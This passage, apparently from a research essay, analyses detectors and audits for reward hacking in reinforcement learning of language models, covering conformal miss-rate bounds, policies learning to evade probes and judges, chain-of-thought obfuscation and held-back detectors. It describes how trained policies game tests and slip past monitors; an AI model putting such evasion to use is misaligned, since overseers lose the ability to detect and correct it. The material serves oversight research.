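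New kinds of hack are the main gap in all these versions. If a share q of the new hacks are further from the old ones than the set distance, the miss rate can reach α₁ + q. In the example at the start of this section, q would approach 99% if the rare trick were outside that distance.

### Predicting the policy's response

Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2024), in *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, replace the distance with a model of how people respond to a decision rule, such as loan applicants who learn what a credit score rewards. The developer specifies a set D of possible responses, each of which turns an original input into an altered one. For each calibration example, the method uses the worst score that any response in D produces. For hacks, the guarantee becomes

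P(the detector clears the hack after at least one response in D) ≤ α₁.

The policy's responses can depend on the detector's scores in any way, but the developer has to fix the set of responses without using the calibrated threshold. Since the policy will respond to that threshold, Csillag and colleagues suggest including the best response to every possible threshold. A larger set makes the detector more cautious, as does a larger distance.

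The guarantee also assumes that the true label stays the same. For reward hacking, this means each new hack must be an altered version of an old one. This assumption is false for a policy that used to fail honestly at hard tasks and now hacks them, because its new hacks are altered versions of honest runs.

If the real response isn't in D, the miss rate can rise by as much as the average total variation distance between the real response and the closest one in D. If that distance is 0.1, a 10% bound on the miss rate becomes 20%. If the responses are deterministic, predicting a slightly different transcript gives a distance of 1, which makes the bound useless. Csillag and colleagues therefore recommend including randomness in the modelled responses.

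They propose several ways to build D, including simulating people with a language model. For reward hacking, a developer could train several copies of the policy against the detector and use their behaviour to model how the next one will respond. An experiment by Wong and colleagues suggests that this is unreliable. They trained a probe on outputs from three runs without a detector, then repeated those runs with the probe in training. None ended in reward hacking, and training didn't lower the probe's scores. In seven runs that differed mainly in the order of the data, the probe still suppressed hacking, but training lowered its scores by 0.32 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the model or task could have a larger effect than changing the data order.

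Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help a developer choose which responses to include, but the guarantee would still depend on including the right ones.

### Keeping the detector out of the reward

When a detector only records its scores, training does not directly favour hacks that the detector misses over hacks it flags. The policy can still learn to hack, and the detector's error rates can still drift.

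It is hard to keep the detector and the policy fully separate. A developer who uses the flags to choose between checkpoints, remove tasks or stop a run passes information from the detector to the policy. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes how a penalty on a model's final answer can also affect its chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning. Reasoning that looks safe may make a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both. A detector that reads only the reasoning may therefore get worse even if the developer never used it in the reward.

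A common compromise is to train against one detector and hold another back for measurement. The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that using a detector to accept or reject finished models differs fundamentally from training against it. If half of all training runs produce a policy that hacks, and a held-back detector passes 90% of the clean policies and 30% of the hacking ones, then 75% of the policies that pass are clean. If training had taught every policy to pass, only 50% would be clean.

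This works less well when the detector is weak and clean policies are rare. In the post's example, 1% of models are aligned and these are only twice as likely to pass as the others, so a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned from 1% to only about 2%.

Repeated use also makes the held-back detector less reliable. If a developer's training method always produces policies that hack, and each has an independent 30% chance of passing, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten will pass. A developer who retrains until a policy passes is therefore optimising against the detector, though more slowly than by training against it directly.

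Wong and colleagues found that all three held-back judges lost about a third of their accuracy, even though none was part of the reward. But all four judges in the study used the same prompt and read the same responses, and they note that stronger judges or better prompts might do better. A held-back detector that uses different evidence, such as hidden tests or the grader's records, seems more likely to keep working.

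Once training stops, the policy is fixed, and calibrating on fresh labels restores the guarantee for any detector, including the one used in training, though that detector may no longer be useful. If the remaining hacks have the same distribution of scores as honest runs, a detector limited to missing 5% of hacks can clear only about 5% of honest runs. Keeping a detector out of training doesn't make the guarantee more valid, but that detector may still separate hacks from honest runs when the developer calibrates it.

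### Audits that the policy can't anticipate

Training can't teach a policy to avoid selection for a random audit, so the bound on cleared runs described earlier still holds. It can only make hacks harder for the auditor to recognise. If audit results feed into the reward, the policy can eventually learn to evade the auditor as it would a detector, but audits used only for measurement avoid this problem.

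Audits that affect the reward must also be frequent enough, or carry a large enough penalty, to remove the incentive to hack. In Li and colleagues' experiment, random audits at a rate of one in three reduced a hack's average reward from 3.5 points to 1.5. An honest attempt with a 35% chance of success earns almost the same, 1.55 points on average. This may help explain why random audits left so much hacking in place, although the 35% success rate comes from Wong and colleagues' runs and may not match Li and colleagues' model exactly.

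### Should detectors be used in training?

The best argument for training the policy against the detector is that it can reduce reward hacking. In the medical environment, Wong and colleagues lowered the probe's threshold, replaced hard questions with easier ones and dropped flagged responses instead of penalising them. Hacking fell by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a policy trained without the loophole, and performance fell by 1.2 points. In the biography environment, a stronger judge with a lower threshold cut hacking by 86.2 points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9 points.

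These successes required many more false alarms than a developer would normally accept. On held-out data, the medical probe flagged 48% of honest responses. Dropping about half of the honest responses is tolerable if the rest are still good training data, but a conformal threshold set for 5% false alarms would have ruled this detector out. A stronger penalty isn't always better. On the programming problems, when the penalty grew with the probe's score and had twice the usual weight, 40% of runs ended with a policy that returned only wrong answers.

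In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) prepare the detector for this pressure by training it to catch a model that is learning to exploit a reward model undetected. They then freeze the detector and use it to reduce the reward of suspicious responses when training a new policy. With Llama-3.1-8B, the share of programming answers that gamed the tests fell from 56.9% to 18.4%. The share was 3.8% before reinforcement learning.

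GPT-4 decided which answers counted as gaming, so this result depends on another detector that may have become less accurate. The share of problems solved on held-out tests doesn't depend on GPT-4's judgment, and it rose slightly, from 37.1% to 38.4%. The method probably reduces hacking, but it gives no bound on how much hacking the frozen classifier will miss.

The argument against training against a detector is that the developer may no longer be able to tell whether the training worked. A fall in flags can mean that the policy has stopped hacking or that the detector no longer catches the hacks. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* says that training against detectors can help in studying how to remove misalignment, and is more useful the more robust the detector is. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the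 post on held-back detectors, argues that developers should train on some measures and hold others back, and that the ones held back determine how well developers can still measure alignment.

For reward hacking, it seems reasonable to use a robust detector that needs little compute in the reward and to keep audit results out of the reward. The developer should then treat the detector's calibrated miss rate as no longer valid from the first policy update, and base any claim about the finished policy on runs audited after training.
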